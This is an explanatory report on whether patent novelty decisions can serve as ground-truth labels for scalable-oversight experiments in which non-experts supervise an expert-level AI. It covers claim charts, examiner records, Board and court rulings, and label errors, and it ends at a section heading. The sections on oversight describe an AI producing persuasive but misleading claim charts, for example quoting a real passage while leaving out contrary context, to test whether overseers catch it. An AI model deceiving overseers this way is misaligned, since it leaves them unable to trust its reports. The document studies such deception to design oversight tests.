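# Patent novelty judgments as a test of how well people can oversee expert-level AI

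## What a patent novelty judgment is and what an oversight test needs

A patent is a legal right to stop other people, for a limited time, from making, using or selling an invention. A government office grants it only if the invention is new. To decide that, someone has to compare the wording of the patent, piece by piece, with what the public could already find out. Specialists do this work, and AI systems now attempt it too. AI safety researchers want to know how people can check the work of an AI system that knows more about a subject than they do, and patents could be a way to test this. For patent questions, unlike most expert questions, researchers often have an independent answer to compare with the AI's, because offices, review boards and courts publish reasoned decisions about the same inventions, sometimes years after the first analysis.

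### Claims, features and prior art

The most important part of a patent in law is the claim, a single sentence that defines what the patent protects. A patent usually has several claims, plus a description and drawings that explain the invention. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty et al., 2026) treats a claim as a combination of features, each a component, step or characteristic of the invention. US law calls a feature an element or a limitation. The paper gives the example of a method of classifying text, with features such as converting the text into tokens and applying a neural network to them. In the paper's dataset of computing and communications patents, a first claim had about six features on average.

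Prior art is, roughly, what was public before the relevant date. Under section 102 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, it includes earlier patents and printed publications, public use, sales, and anything else open to the public before the application's effective filing date. It also includes patent applications by other inventors that were already on file at that date but were made public only later. The European Patent Convention, the treaty behind European patents, has much the same two parts, set out in the European Patent Office's *Article 54 Novelty*. However, US law disregards an inventor's own disclosures in the year before filing, while Article 54 does not. An invention that its inventor described on a website eight months before filing can therefore still be new in the United States but not in Europe.

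A single prior-art document, when someone sets it against a claim, is a reference.

### The novelty rule

A patent claim lacks novelty if one reference discloses every feature of the claim, expressly or inherently, arranged as the claim requires. If one feature is missing, the claim is new over that reference. US lawyers call lack of novelty anticipation. *Anticipation*, a section of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, takes the rule from a 1987 appeal decision, Verdegaal v. Union Oil.

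An examiner may not fill a gap in one document with a passage from a second, but may use the second to help explain the first. In a training example from the USPTO's *vILT Combined 102 and 103 Workshop DEC2018* (2018), a claim requires enough of the drug indomethacin to inhibit the body's synthesis of prostaglandins. An earlier document describes using indomethacin against inflammation, and another shows that the drug reduces inflammation by inhibiting that synthesis. The claim fails over the first document alone, because the second adds no feature and only explains what the first already contained.

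This is what "inherently" means, and the standard is high. According to the US decisions collected in *102*, a feature is inherent only if it is necessarily present, not just probably or possibly present. European examiners ask what a skilled reader could derive "directly and unambiguously" from the document. The European Patent Office's *Implicit features or well-known equivalents*, a page of its guidelines for examiners, gives the example of a document that describes rubber in a use that plainly relies on its elasticity. That document discloses an elastic material even if it never uses the word "elastic". Since April 2026, the office has applied the same standard to a narrow numerical range picked out of a broader known one, replacing a more complicated test, according to the law firm Reddie & Grose's *Updated EPO Guidelines come into force on 1 April 2026*.

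The document must also arrange the elements as the claim does. In Net MoneyIN v. VeriSign, which Filewrapper's *Federal Circuit reaffirms anticipatory reference must have all elements* (2008) summarises, one document contained all the elements of a claim, but they were split between two separate examples. The Federal Circuit, the US appeal court for patents, held that this was not enough to defeat novelty. In a July 2025 ruling listed in IPPT's *Article 54*, the Unified Patent Court in Europe similarly required the same elements, in the same form, with the same arrangement.

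However, the US manual, in the copy annotated by the patent consultancy BlueIron IP, cites In re Bond (1990) for the point that a reference may use quite different terms from the claim. Because the structure must match but the wording need not, a reader or program that only looks for the same words in both documents will find false matches where the structure differs and miss real ones where only the wording does.

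### A cup with a display

In an invented example, an applicant claims a drinking cup with (a) a double wall, (b) a temperature sensor in the base and (c) a display on the lid. The examiner finds one earlier document, reference R, which shows a cup with a double wall, a temperature sensor in the base and an "indicator" on the wall. The indicator is a small lamp that turns from red to green once the drink is cool enough. R uses "wall" for every outer surface of the cup, and the lamp is on the removable top wall, which most people would call the lid.

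Prior-art mapping means linking each claim feature to the passage that supposedly discloses it. The result is a claim chart:

| Claim feature | Passage in reference R | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) a double wall | Paragraph 12: an inner and an outer wall with an air gap between them | Yes |
| (b) a temperature sensor in the base | Paragraph 15: a heat sensor in the floor of the cup | Yes, in other words |
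| (c) a display on the lid | Paragraph 21: an indicator on the removable top wall, a lamp that turns from red to green | Only if a lamp can be a "display" |

Rows (a) and (b) clearly match. In row (c) the location matches too, since "removable top wall" and "lid" are two names for one part. If the lamp were on the side of the cup, the claim would be novel whatever "display" meant. Because the lamp is on the lid, novelty depends on the meaning of "display". If a display is a screen that shows a reading, R has none and the claim is novel. If a display is anything that gives the drinker a visible signal, the lamp is a display and the claim is not novel. Rereading R will not settle which meaning is right, because nobody disputes what R shows.

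An examiner looks for the meaning of a claim term in the applicant's own patent document. Under USPTO's *Claim Interpretation; Broadest Reasonable Interpretation*, the examiner gives each term the broadest meaning that is reasonable in light of the description. That is normally the ordinary meaning to people in the field, unless the applicant has clearly set out a different one. (Courts, which see the claim after grant, do not use this deliberately broad reading.) So if the description of the cup contains a sentence such as "a display is any element that makes the state of the drink visible", R defeats the claim. Without such a sentence, the applicant can reasonably argue that "display" means a screen.

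Specialists can misjudge what is "reasonable", and the same manual gives examples. The office's appeal board once read "restore hair growth" to mean that the hair must return to its original state, but the Federal Circuit held that some increase in hair was enough. In another case the board treated a crushed rigid foam as a "flexible" foam, and the court found that no one who worked with polyurethane would call it that.

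Even if the narrow reading wins and the cup is novel, the claim can still fail for obviousness, meaning that a skilled person would have arrived at it from what was known. An examiner judging obviousness may combine documents. According to the litigation reference site Patent Court, an element missing from one reference defeats a charge of anticipation, but another reference may supply it when the charge is obviousness. If a second document shows a kettle with a temperature screen on its lid, the examiner can ask whether a designer who had both documents would have replaced the lamp with such a screen. Even without a second document, the argument that a screen is a well-known substitute for a lamp concerns obviousness, and European guidelines expressly exclude it from novelty. Novelty is the better starting point for a test of oversight because it depends on what one text discloses, rather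 than on what someone would have thought of doing, so an overseer can at least point to the passage in dispute.

### From application to challenge

The applicant files a description and claims. The office searches for prior art, and an examiner records how the claims compare with it in a search opinion in Europe or an office action in the United States. In the US office, according to *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (Ikoma and Mitamura, 2025), the applicant then amends the claims or disputes the objection and the examiner compares again, and this repeats until the office grants or refuses the patent. The applicant for the cup might change "a display" to "a screen that shows the temperature in degrees", and the claim the office granted would then differ from the one it rejected. After grant, a competitor can still challenge the patent by opposition at the European Patent Office, in court,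 or by inter partes review in the United States. Inter partes review is a trial before the US office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board in which the challenger relies on patents and printed publications.

One such attack, over heated tobacco, was much like the cup example. Philip Morris held a European patent whose first claim had four features. Yunnan Tobacco International opposed it, relying partly on an earlier document that showed a tobacco sheet wound into a spiral. According to the European Patent Office's *Datasheet for the decision of 11 December 2025* (2025), both sides agreed that this document disclosed three of the four features. The fourth was a "gathered sheet". In the tobacco trade, that phrase means a sheet folded and convoluted to fill a three-dimensional space, and on that reading the office's Opposition Division found the claim novel in December 2021.

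But the patent had its own definition of "gathered", which paragraph 35 extended to sheets that were "otherwise compressed or constricted" across the axis of the rod. The Opposition Division had disregarded this paragraph on the principle that a clear claim can be read without the description. The appeal board doubted the principle and referred the matter to the Enlarged Board of Appeal, which settles conflicts in the case law. In the European Patent Office's *Decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal dated 18 June 2025* (2025), the Enlarged Board ruled that one must always consult the description and drawings. It added that finding a claim clear already involves interpreting it.

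Six months later the appeal board applied the definition. It reasoned that winding a sheet into a cylinder compresses the sheet, and held that the claim was not novel over the same document. Philip Morris had offered to delete paragraph 35, but the board refused because the claim would then have covered articles it had not covered before. The board revoked the patent, according to the patent firm V.O.

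### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Suppose an AI system draws up the claim chart. The overseer, who has to accept or reject it, may know little about the technology and less about patent law. Checking the chart from scratch is slow because the overseer would have to read an earlier document with half a dozen features in mind. The earlier documents in Knappich and colleagues' collection average nearly 11,700 words.

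This is a small instance of the problem of scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), define as supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, describes it in terms of training, as the problem of correctly rewarding the behaviour one wants from an AI when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour. The term also covers the methods researchers propose as solutions, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person or a weaker model judges. The institute wants benchmarks for such methods because they are hard to improve without a way to find out where they fail.

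If the overseer cannot tell whether the AI is right, the experimenter usually cannot either. Sandwiching is a way around this problem. The experimenter picks a task on which specialists succeed but non-experts and the AI, each working alone, fall short. The AI knows things the non-experts do not, so it sits between them and the specialists, which gives the method its name. The non-experts then supervise the AI using the method under study. They get no help from specialists, whose answers are used only for scoring at the end. In the first trial of this design, people who questioned an unreliable chatbot gave better answers than either they or the chatbot gave alone.

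Patents change the last step, because the experimenter need not hire specialists to produce answers. Examiners, board members and judges write them down as part of their work. If the experimenter picks cases that are still pending, the answer is also a late label, one that did not exist when the AI and the overseer gave their verdicts. The experimenter then has to wait for it, possibly for years. Four years passed between the two decisions on the gathered sheet.

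### What the test has to provide

The sandwiching design implies four requirements for a test that can tell a good oversight method from a bad one.

1. The AI knows more than the overseer. On the cases in the test, the AI alone should be right more often than the overseer alone. If it is not, the overseer does best to ignore it, and the experiment measures nothing but the overseer's own skill.
2. The AI has a real chance of misleading the overseer. Some of its analyses must be wrong, by accident or because the experimenter told it to argue for the wrong side, and the wrong ones must look about as good as the right ones.
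3. The overseer cannot see the answer, either directly, by looking up the decision, or indirectly, through some trace of it in the materials.
4. The answers are accurate enough to rank oversight methods. They need not be perfect, but their errors must not put the worse method on top.

The cup example shows how easily a chart could meet the second requirement. A misleading chart might quote paragraph 21 of R word for word, enter "yes" in the last column, and leave out that the patent's description refers throughout to a screen with figures on it. An overseer who only checked that the quoted passages exist would accept the chart.

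A little evidence suggests that unaided readers find such judgments hard. In the US study by Ikoma and Mitamura, one author tried to classify twenty claims as novel or not, given the claim and the passages that the examiner had cited, and got twelve right. Guessing would get ten right on average, so with one reader and twenty cases the result could easily be luck. The study's explanation of the errors is more useful than the score. The reader lacked the drawings and the fuller technical account, sometimes lacked specialist knowledge, and could differ from the examiner over whether a claim fell under a broader concept in the earlier text. A fluent AI could fill these gaps with a correct explanation or a false one.

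A numerical example explains the fourth requirement. Suppose overseers who use method A reach the correct verdict in 80 per cent of cases, and those who use method B in 70 per cent. If one label in ten is wrong, at random, A scores 74 per cent against the labels and B scores 66. The gap shrinks and the experimenter needs more cases to detect it, but A still scores higher. Now suppose the wrong labels fall exactly where the AI's argument is most persuasive, because the examiner was misled by the same surface resemblance between lamp and display. If A's overseers reject the argument in all these cases and B's accept it in all of them, A drops to 70 per cent and B rises to 80. B now ranks above A even though the number of wrong labels is the same, so the result depends on which cases are mislabelled as well as how many.

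### Predicting a decision and being right about the claim

Each label in such a test records what an authority decided, which may differ from whether the claim was in fact new. An AI can be good at predicting the decision without being good at judging novelty, or the reverse. In 2021, a system that knew the Opposition Division's habits well would have called the gathered-sheet claim novel, while a system that took the definition in paragraph 35 seriously would have called it not novel. The first system would be scored correct under the 2021 decision and the second under the 2025 decision, even though neither the claim nor the earlier document had changed.

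The distinction holds for row (b) of the cup's chart. Whether paragraph 15 of R describes a sensor in the base does not depend on who is deciding, and an examiner who overlooked that paragraph made a mistake. The distinction is weaker for row (c), because how to read "display" is partly a matter of legal convention. A claim means in law whatever the last competent tribunal holds it to mean, so a final ruling on that word may be as close to a fact as anyone will get. An office can also grant a claim only because nobody found the document that would have defeated it. Even a careful examiner's chart is incomplete evidence. Knappich and colleagues treat a cited passage as a reliable sign that the feature is there, but warn that a passage the examiner did not cite may also disclose it.

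The 
difference between the examiner's label and the correct verdict matters more as the AI improves. When a weak system disagrees with the label, the system is probably wrong, and an overseer who rejects its chart deserves the point. Once the system reads technical documents better than an examiner who had a few hours for the case, more of the disagreements will come from the examiner's mistakes. Because the test scores both cases against the label, an overseer will then lose the point for accepting a correct chart and gain it for rejecting that chart out of mere suspicion.

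## Taking answers from the patent office's examination record

The largest source of labels is the file a patent office compiles while examining an application. Examiners write the documents in this file to tell one applicant what is wrong with one set of claims, so each document leaves out something a test would need.

### Search reports and their letters

A European search report lists documents. Beside each one, the examiner puts a letter, the numbers of the claims the document relates to and, usually, the passages to read. X means that the document defeats the claim alone, Y means that it does so in combination with another document, and A means that it is background and does not defeat the claim. For the cup with a display, the entry for reference R might be X, claims 1 to 3, paragraphs 10 to 25.

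Researchers like these letters because so many are available in machine-readable form. Blume, Heidari and Hewel (2024), in *Comparing Complex Concepts with Transformers*, collected 467,558 X and A citations against first claims in reports from 2012 onwards. They took X to mean that the cited document destroys the claim's novelty, and A to mean that it does not.

Examiners also use X for a document that makes a claim obvious without help from a second one. Suppose the examiner thinks that R's lamp is not a display, but that any designer would have replaced it with a screen. R still gets an X, although the claim is novel over R. Telling the two kinds of X apart requires reading the examiner's reasons, which the search report does not contain.

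Even an X based on novelty is only a first opinion. The examiner assigns it before hearing from the applicant and, as Blume and colleagues point out, may drop the objection after a rebuttal. Nobody corrects the published report afterward, so the X stays in any dataset built from it.

The passages are less reliable than the letters. When Knappich and colleagues compared search reports with the more detailed search opinions, they found that only 19 per cent of the passages cited in the reports also appeared in the opinions. They say this is mainly because reports often pool the passages for several claims and because examiners merge ranges for brevity, citing paragraphs 10 to 20, say, when they mean 10 to 13, 16 to 18, and 20. The proportion is the same in the invented entry for the cup, where the claim chart uses three of the sixteen cited paragraphs (12, 15 and 21). An AI that picked one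 of the sixteen at random would always match the search report but would match the chart less than a fifth of the time.

Some of the other 81 per cent of passages bear on other claims, so they are not all mistakes. But an experimenter who scores charts against these passages will rate a careless mapping as highly as a careful one.

### Search opinions

The examiner's reasons are in the search opinion, which the applicant receives with the search report. When the objection is lack of novelty, the examiner often writes a claim chart in sentence form, restating the claim and citing in parentheses after each feature the passages of the closest document that disclose it.

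Extracting answers from the examination record takes work. Knappich and colleagues used a vision-language model, an AI system that reads images as well as text, to transcribe the scanned pages. Of about 65,000 applications with an opinion, about 19,000 had an opinion that set out the whole first claim with references. The researchers then removed unreadable documents, objections based on obviousness, and cases where they could not obtain the earlier document or locate the cited passages, which left 4,400. They used only applications that the office eventually granted, so the data excludes inventions that never received a patent.

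Opinions also leave much uncited. On average, the examiners cited passages for about four and a half of a claim's six features. Since they had concluded that the claim was not novel, they must have thought the remaining features were in the document too, but they didn't record where. An examiner who has found one adequate passage also has no reason to list a second. Examiners have probably also compared the claim with several documents and written up only the best match, so an uncited document may be irrelevant or nearly as good as the cited one.

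To reduce the problem, the researchers give an uncited passage partial credit based on how many words it shares, in the same order, with a cited one. They argue that wording is fairly consistent within a single document. This seems reasonable for a passage that repeats the cited one, but it fails when wording and content don't match. The method gives too little credit to a drawing caption that discloses the lamp on the lid in other words, and too much to a paragraph that describes a similar lamp on the side of the cup.

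A label taken from a European search opinion is mostly one examiner's judgment. The researchers attribute European examination's good reputation for quality to the rule that at least three examiners decide jointly, but this applies only to the final decision to grant or refuse. Under the treaty, one of the three normally does the earlier work, including the search opinion.

The European Patent Office publishes an application about eighteen months after its earliest filing date, with the search report if it is ready, and from then on anyone can read the search opinion in the online file. An outsider therefore usually sees the claim and the examiner's first view of it on the same day, so there is also no time to collect verdicts before the examiner's view is public. The exceptions are applications that the office publishes before the search report is ready.

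### Office actions, replies and allowances

An American examiner's first office action gives both the search results and the examiner's reasons. *USPTO Patent Prosecution Research Data* (Lu, Myers and Beliveau, 2017) describes a dataset of 4.4 million office actions, which the office mailed between 2008 and mid-2017 in 2.2 million applications. Examiners tend to state each rejection in a standard sentence that gives the claims, the section of the statute and the reference. The researchers used one program to split this sentence into its parts and another to classify the headings and standard paragraphs around it. The two programs agreed on the type of rejection in 95 per cent of cases.

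About 42 per cent of the office actions contain a novelty rejection and 79 per cent an obviousness rejection. The statute section cited in each rejection distinguishes the two grounds, whereas an X in a search report can refer to either. The program must handle novelty rejections that cite two documents carefully, because the second may only explain a term in the first, as with the drug indomethacin.

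Obviousness rejections also contain information about novelty. The examiner normally states which feature the main document lacks, to explain why a second document is needed. Search opinions on novelty do not provide this explicit finding that a feature is missing. However, a claim rejected only for obviousness is not necessarily novel, because an examiner who has one sufficient ground for rejection has less reason to work out whether another applies.

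The applicant has three months to reply, or up to six for a fee. An examiner who is not persuaded issues a final rejection, although the applicant can still pay to continue or appeal. Novelty rejections appear in nearly half of the non-final actions in the dataset and in 32 per cent of the final ones. Many novelty objections evidently disappear before the final action, but the figures do not separate those the applicant rebutted from those the applicant avoided by changing the claim.

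If the examiner is satisfied, the office sends a notice of allowance that lists the allowed claims. The examiner may add reasons, typically naming a feature that appears in none of the documents considered. An allowance implies that the claim is novel over everything the examiner considered, but it may not be novel over documents that nobody found.

All these papers become public when the application does. The dataset, however, omits allowances, replies and the text of the claims, and it does not record how each case ended. It also excludes applications that the examiner allowed at once, so it lacks the claims that gave examiners the least trouble. It covers more than 80 per cent of published applications for most of the older filing years, but only 64 per cent for 2010, because of faulty files. According to the USPTO's *Office Action Research Dataset for Patents*, the office no longer updates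 the dataset. A programming interface now supplies the actions mailed from October 2017 until 30 days before the current date.

### Matching the label to the claim text

Most mistakes with these records come from attaching a decision to the wrong version of a claim. Suppose the examiner rejects the cup over R, then allows it once the applicant has changed the display to a screen. Even though every document in the file is correct, a program will wrongly label the original cup as novel if it joins the final outcome to the original text, or the version with the screen as old if it joins the first rejection to the granted text.

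The remedy is to keep two cases: the claim as filed, which the examiner judged not novel over R in the first action, and the claim as allowed, which the examiner judged novel over R by allowing it. Knappich and colleagues build their dataset this way, comparing the original and the granted claim with the same earlier document. The decision to allow the amended claim was probably an informed one, because the examiner had already read R closely enough to reject a claim over it.

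The first label is less reliable than the second, because an applicant may amend a claim even when they think the rejection is mistaken. A slightly narrower patent this year can be worth more than a broader one after an appeal. In that case nobody has tested the rejection. The label is more reliable if the applicant argues for the unchanged claim and the examiner answers the argument and maintains the rejection. If the examiner instead allows the unchanged claim, the office has decided that the first label was wrong, and an experimenter should replace it.

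Amendments can also supply labels for single features. Knappich and colleagues compare the filed and granted texts character by character and treat whatever the applicant added as the part that made the claim novel. They call this a strong proxy, but it is weakest when a cautious attorney adds two features where one would have been enough, or adds words to clarify a phrase. The risk of a wrong label is greater with American files, because most office actions contain an obviousness rejection and the new words may be a response to that.

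### Who supplied the reference

US patents list the documents cited during examination. Applicants and examiners both contribute to this list, but for different reasons, so not every document listed is necessarily relevant prior art. Applicants must disclose any relevant documents they know of, but they don't have to search for them. Examiners search for documents to test the claims against.

Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009), in *Applicant and Examiner Citations in U.S. Patents*, measured the share of citations that came from examiners on all US patents granted from 2001 to 2003, when the office had just begun to mark who supplied each citation. Examiners had added 63 per cent of the citations on the average patent, and every citation on 40 per cent of patents. These figures may overstate what examiners found themselves. Lu and colleagues explain that when the applicant and the examiner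 both cite a document, the front page of the patent credits only the examiner. Their dataset avoids this problem by using the separate forms on which each side listed its documents.

Examiners do not base their decisions on most of the documents on the list. Only about 21 per cent of the 58.9 million pairs of applications and cited documents in that dataset involve a document that the examiner cited in an office action. In *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2010) studied the examination of more than a thousand cases and found, to their surprise, that examiners relied almost exclusively on prior art they had found themselves. According to *Do US patent examiners consider applicant-submitted prior art?* (2014), a summary of the study, examiners' rejections used about 2 per cent of the US patents that applicants had submitted, 2.9 per cent of the foreign patents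 and 1.1 per cent of the other literature. More than 90 per cent of the US patents used in rejections came from the examiners' own searches.

Examiners may seldom use applicants' documents in rejections because applicants know those documents and draft claims to avoid them. But the study found that examiners also seldom used documents submitted after the claims were written, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Examiners also seemed less inclined to use documents that foreign patent offices had found for the same invention, which ought to be better than average. The researchers suggest that people value what they find themselves more than what others give them. The study did not test this explanation, and examiners who are short of time might behave the same way. The study also covered only issued patents, so its count leaves out any submitted document that stopped a patent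 from issuing.

A document that the applicant listed but the examiner never discussed is a poor source of "novel over this reference" labels, because the examiner may have compared it with the claim and found that it lacked a claimed feature, or may hardly have looked at it.

### Time and workload

Examiners have little time to look. A 2001 estimate, quoted in the same summary, was about 18 hours per application for the entire process. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied what happens when examiners have less time. The US office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the grades, so the researchers could compare each examiner's work before and after a promotion that cut the hours per case. Their data covered 1.4 million applications that the office disposed of between 2002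 and 2012. Within a technology group, the office assigns cases more or less at random, so it is unlikely that promoted examiners were getting easier ones.

The study found that examiners with less time searched less, made fewer obviousness rejections and granted more patents. A grant that followed a thin search is a bad label for the question "is this claim new?", because the examiner may have missed a document that would have defeated the claim. It is a better label for "is this claim new over reference R?", provided the examiner had R. Time pressure had the strongest effect on obviousness, which takes longest to argue. So a novelty test that supplies the reference avoids much of the problem, though a hurried examiner may still have misread the reference.

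The pressure has grown recently. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that the backlog of unexamined applications had reached about 838,000 in January 2025. The patent office responded by requiring examiners to review more applications, cutting their training and expanding their use of AI search tools. By August 2026 the backlog was down to about 756,000, but examiners were leaving at 7.6 per cent a year, compared with 2.9 per cent in fiscal year 2020. GAO thinks the office is unlikely to reach its target of under 599,000 before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

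GAO also warns that these measures could reduce the quality of examination. It bases this warning on interviews with examiners, their union, former officials and others, not on a count of wrong decisions. The warning fits what GAO heard in 2025 from focus groups of nearly 50 examiners, who said they put the number of applications reviewed ahead of the quality of the review. GAO found that supervisors' quality reviews probably make examiners' work look better than it is.

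An experimenter should therefore record the date of every label and not assume that an error rate measured on decisions from 2015 still holds for those from 2026. Examiners also differ in strictness, so recording who made each decision is also useful.

The backlog is useful as a plentiful source of late labels. The US office publishes most applications after about eighteen months, and many of them are then still waiting for a first action. Experimenters who want the office's final decision as the label must wait longer than before, as the average time to reach one rose by 11 per cent between January 2025 and August 2026.

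### Which record to use

The choice depends on how finely the test divides the judgment.

| Question put to the overseer | Best label in the record | Leave unscored |
|---|---|---|
| Does this passage disclose this feature? | A passage cited for that feature in a European search opinion, with the claim as filed | Passages the examiner did not cite |
| Is this feature missing from the reference? | An examiner's written statement that it is missing, in an obviousness rejection or in reasons for allowance | Features on which the examiner wrote nothing |
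| Is the claim novel over this reference? | For "no", a novelty rejection that the examiner maintained against argument. For "yes", a claim that the examiner allowed over a reference used earlier to reject a broader version | Documents that someone merely listed |

Text added by amendment can stand in for the second kind of label when there is no written statement, and an uncontested novelty rejection can stand in for the third. Both substitutes are far more common than the labels they replace, so an experimenter who needs thousands of cases will probably have to use them, and should check a sample by hand against the full file. Search report letters are best used only to find candidate cases, because an X shows that an examiner saw a serious problem but not what the problem was.

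## Taking answers from appeals, inter partes reviews and court cases

If an applicant or a competitor thinks an examiner got a claim wrong, they can challenge the decision before another body, such as the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (the Board), a court or, in Europe, an opposition division. These bodies usually hear both sides and spend much longer on a claim than an examiner can. Their decisions also come later, so an experimenter can pick pending cases and use the decisions as late labels.

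### Appeals by rejected applicants

In the United States, an applicant whose claims the examiner has rejected twice may appeal. The applicant files a brief, the examiner answers it, and a panel of judges affirms or reverses each rejection. The panel works from the examiner's file and reads the claims as broadly as the examiner did. In the cup example, it would decide whether the examiner was right to treat R's lamp as a "display", with the claim and the reference unchanged. Appeal decisions match the overseer's question more closely than any other source of late labels does.

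The answers also arrive fairly quickly now. According to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026), the average wait for an appeal decision fell from 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine in April 2026.

A reversal means the examiner's reasons did not justify the rejection. The claim may still not be new, because the panel does not search for other documents. Appealed rejections are also an unusual sample. An applicant who expects to lose will normally amend the claim or give up, and an examiner who finds the brief persuasive can withdraw the rejection before the panel sees it. The panel therefore mainly decides cases in which each side has heard the other's argument and they still disagree.

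### How an inter partes review works

Inter partes review begins with a petition, in which the challenger names the claims it is attacking and sets out where earlier documents disclose each of their features. The petition usually includes a statement from a technical expert. Morgan Lewis' *PTAB Digest* explains that challengers can argue only lack of novelty or obviousness and must wait until nine months after grant. Before then, they can use a separate procedure called post-grant review.

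About six months after the petition, the office decides whether to open a trial, a step called institution. It can open one only if there is a "reasonable likelihood" that the challenger would win on at least one claim (Khan, Ozdamar and Matlock-Colangelo, 2020, *5 Takeaways From Post-SAS Inter Partes Reviews*, quoting the statute). Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, a Board that opens a trial must decide every claim the petition challenges. A decision to institute is therefore a poor label for any single claim, because the challenge to that claim may not have met the test.

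During the trial, both sides submit evidence, question each other's experts and argue before three judges. The judges normally issue a final written decision within a year of institution, or about eighteen months after the petition. For *Prior Art in Inter Partes Review*, Yelderman (2019) read a year's worth of these decisions and found them easy to code. Many end with a table that lists the legal ground and the references for each claim, and the patent office provides the documents for free.

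The losing side can appeal to the Federal Circuit, which often adds another year or more. The court issued 34 opinions in such appeals between September and November 2025, according to Finnegan's *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics For September-November 2025* (2026). Yelderman expected appeals to change few of the labels, since the court affirms most Board decisions. But an affirmance adds only limited support for a label. Whether a reference discloses a claim is a question of fact, so the court asks only whether the evidence could reasonably support the Board's finding.

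Most petitions never reach a final decision. The outcomes below come from USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025), which covers the fiscal year to September 2025, and its *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026), which covers the following six months. Both include a small number of post-grant reviews.

| Outcome of petition | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | Oct 2025 to March 2026 |
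|---|---|---|
| Office refused to institute | 644 (44%) | 458 (52%) |
| Parties settled | 368 (25%) | 111 (13%) |
| Dismissed, or owner conceded | 71 (5%) | 62 (7%) |
| Final decision: all claims unpatentable | 250 (17%) | 149 (17%) |
| Final decision: mixed | 75 (5%) | 46 (5%) |
| Final decision: all claims patentable | 62 (4%) | 49 (6%) |
| Total | 1,470 | 875 |

Challengers attacked 22,524 claims in the cases that ended in fiscal year 2025, and the Board gave a final decision on 6,471 of them. It found 78 per cent of those unpatentable. An overseer who rejected every claim without reading it would have been right on 78 per cent of the decided claims. An experimenter who uses these labels needs to balance the patentable and unpatentable claims, or at least report that baseline.

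### How many reviews turn on novelty

Few Board decisions against patents rest on lack of novelty. USPTO's *A study of unpatentability findings in inter partes review* (2024) covered the final decisions of 2021 that found at least one independent claim (one that does not build on another claim) unpatentable. Those 192 decisions contained 304 successful grounds, of which 37, or 12 per cent, were lack of novelty. Yelderman counted individual claims instead and found that 17 per cent of the 6,976 invalidations in decisions from March 2017 to February 2018 rested on lack of novelty. If the 2021 ratio of novelty grounds to decisions still held, the 325 decisions of fiscal year 2025 that went at least partly against the patent would contain about sixty successful novelty grounds, enough for a small experiment but too few for a training set.

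The obviousness decisions are still useful for single features. Judges have to settle what each document discloses before they can ask whether a designer would have combined two of them. According to the law firm Finnegan, a missing element is one of the three most common reasons claims survive a final decision, along with the meaning of the claim and the lack of a reason to combine references. A finding that R has no display on its lid is a label for row (c) of the cup's chart, even though the legal question was obviousness.

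Board decisions are less useful for checking examiners. In the 2021 cases, 93 per cent of the successful grounds relied on at least one document not cited during examination. Only five of the 304 grounds were findings that a claim lacked novelty over a document already cited during examination. The Board usually cancels a claim using a document the examiner did not have, so the cancellation rarely contradicts a label of the form "novel over reference R".

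The office also tested whether examiners could have found the new documents. Reviewers who had not seen the Board's decisions ran 133 new searches with current tools, and in 53 per cent of them found the US patent document on which the challenger had mainly relied. Where all the documents had been in the file from the start, there were often too many to read closely. Of the 17 patents struck down using only such documents, 13 had more than 100 references.

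### Rulings by US courts

A company sued for infringement can argue in its defense that the patent is invalid. US plaintiffs filed 4,547 patent cases in 2025, the most in a decade, according to Global Legal Post's *US district court patent filings hit 10-year high in 2025* (2026). Most patent suits settle, and the rest often take two years or more to reach trial, so validity rulings are much rarer than lawsuits. Yelderman found that in 2016 and early 2017, courts were on course to invalidate about 40 patents a year over prior art, compared with about 280 at the Board.

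Novelty accounts for about half of these court invalidations, a much larger share than at the Board. One likely reason is that courts, unlike the Board, can consider earlier sales and uses, and Yelderman notes that novelty findings in court draw disproportionately on such evidence. If a judge finds that a shop sold the same cup two years before the application, the claim is not new, but there is no document for an AI to map or an overseer to check. Juries commonly answer yes or no for each claim without giving reasons, so it may be unclear from the verdict which feature was in dispute.

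### Opposition and nullity suits in Europe

Anyone can oppose a European patent within nine months of grant. A division of the European Patent Office hears the parties and then revokes the patent, upholds it with amendments or upholds it as granted. The losing side can appeal. The first decision typically takes one to two years and the appeal can take several more, as in the gathered sheet case. Only a few per cent of granted patents are opposed. The decisions contain detailed reasons. An experimenter has to read them because the office can also revoke a patent for faults unrelated to prior art, such as a description that does not explain how to make the invention work.

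In Germany, a challenger who missed the opposition deadline can still bring a nullity suit. The suit goes to the Federal Patent Court in Munich instead of the court that hears the infringement case. According to WIPO's *5.4 Patent invalidity proceedings and invalidity grounds*, seven of the court's panels handle such suits, each with its own technical fields, and the threshold for filing one is low. The first decision usually takes about two years, and the losing side can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

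These suits often succeed. Henkel and Zischka (2015), in *Why most patents are invalid*, report that 45 per cent of the Federal Patent Court's decisions from 2010 to 2012 declared the patent wholly invalid and another 33 per cent partly invalid. Lawyers disagree about whether every partial invalidation should count as a loss for the owner. *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* (2016) argues that it should not, because the court often adds only a minor limitation and the owner can still enforce the patent.

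That point is fair about business but matters little for an oversight test, where each label applies to the exact text of a claim. A partial invalidation supplies two labels, one for the original claim and one for the narrowed version, as an amendment during examination does.

### Why the same claim can receive two answers

Two authorities can rule differently on one claim without either making a mistake, because they answer slightly different questions.

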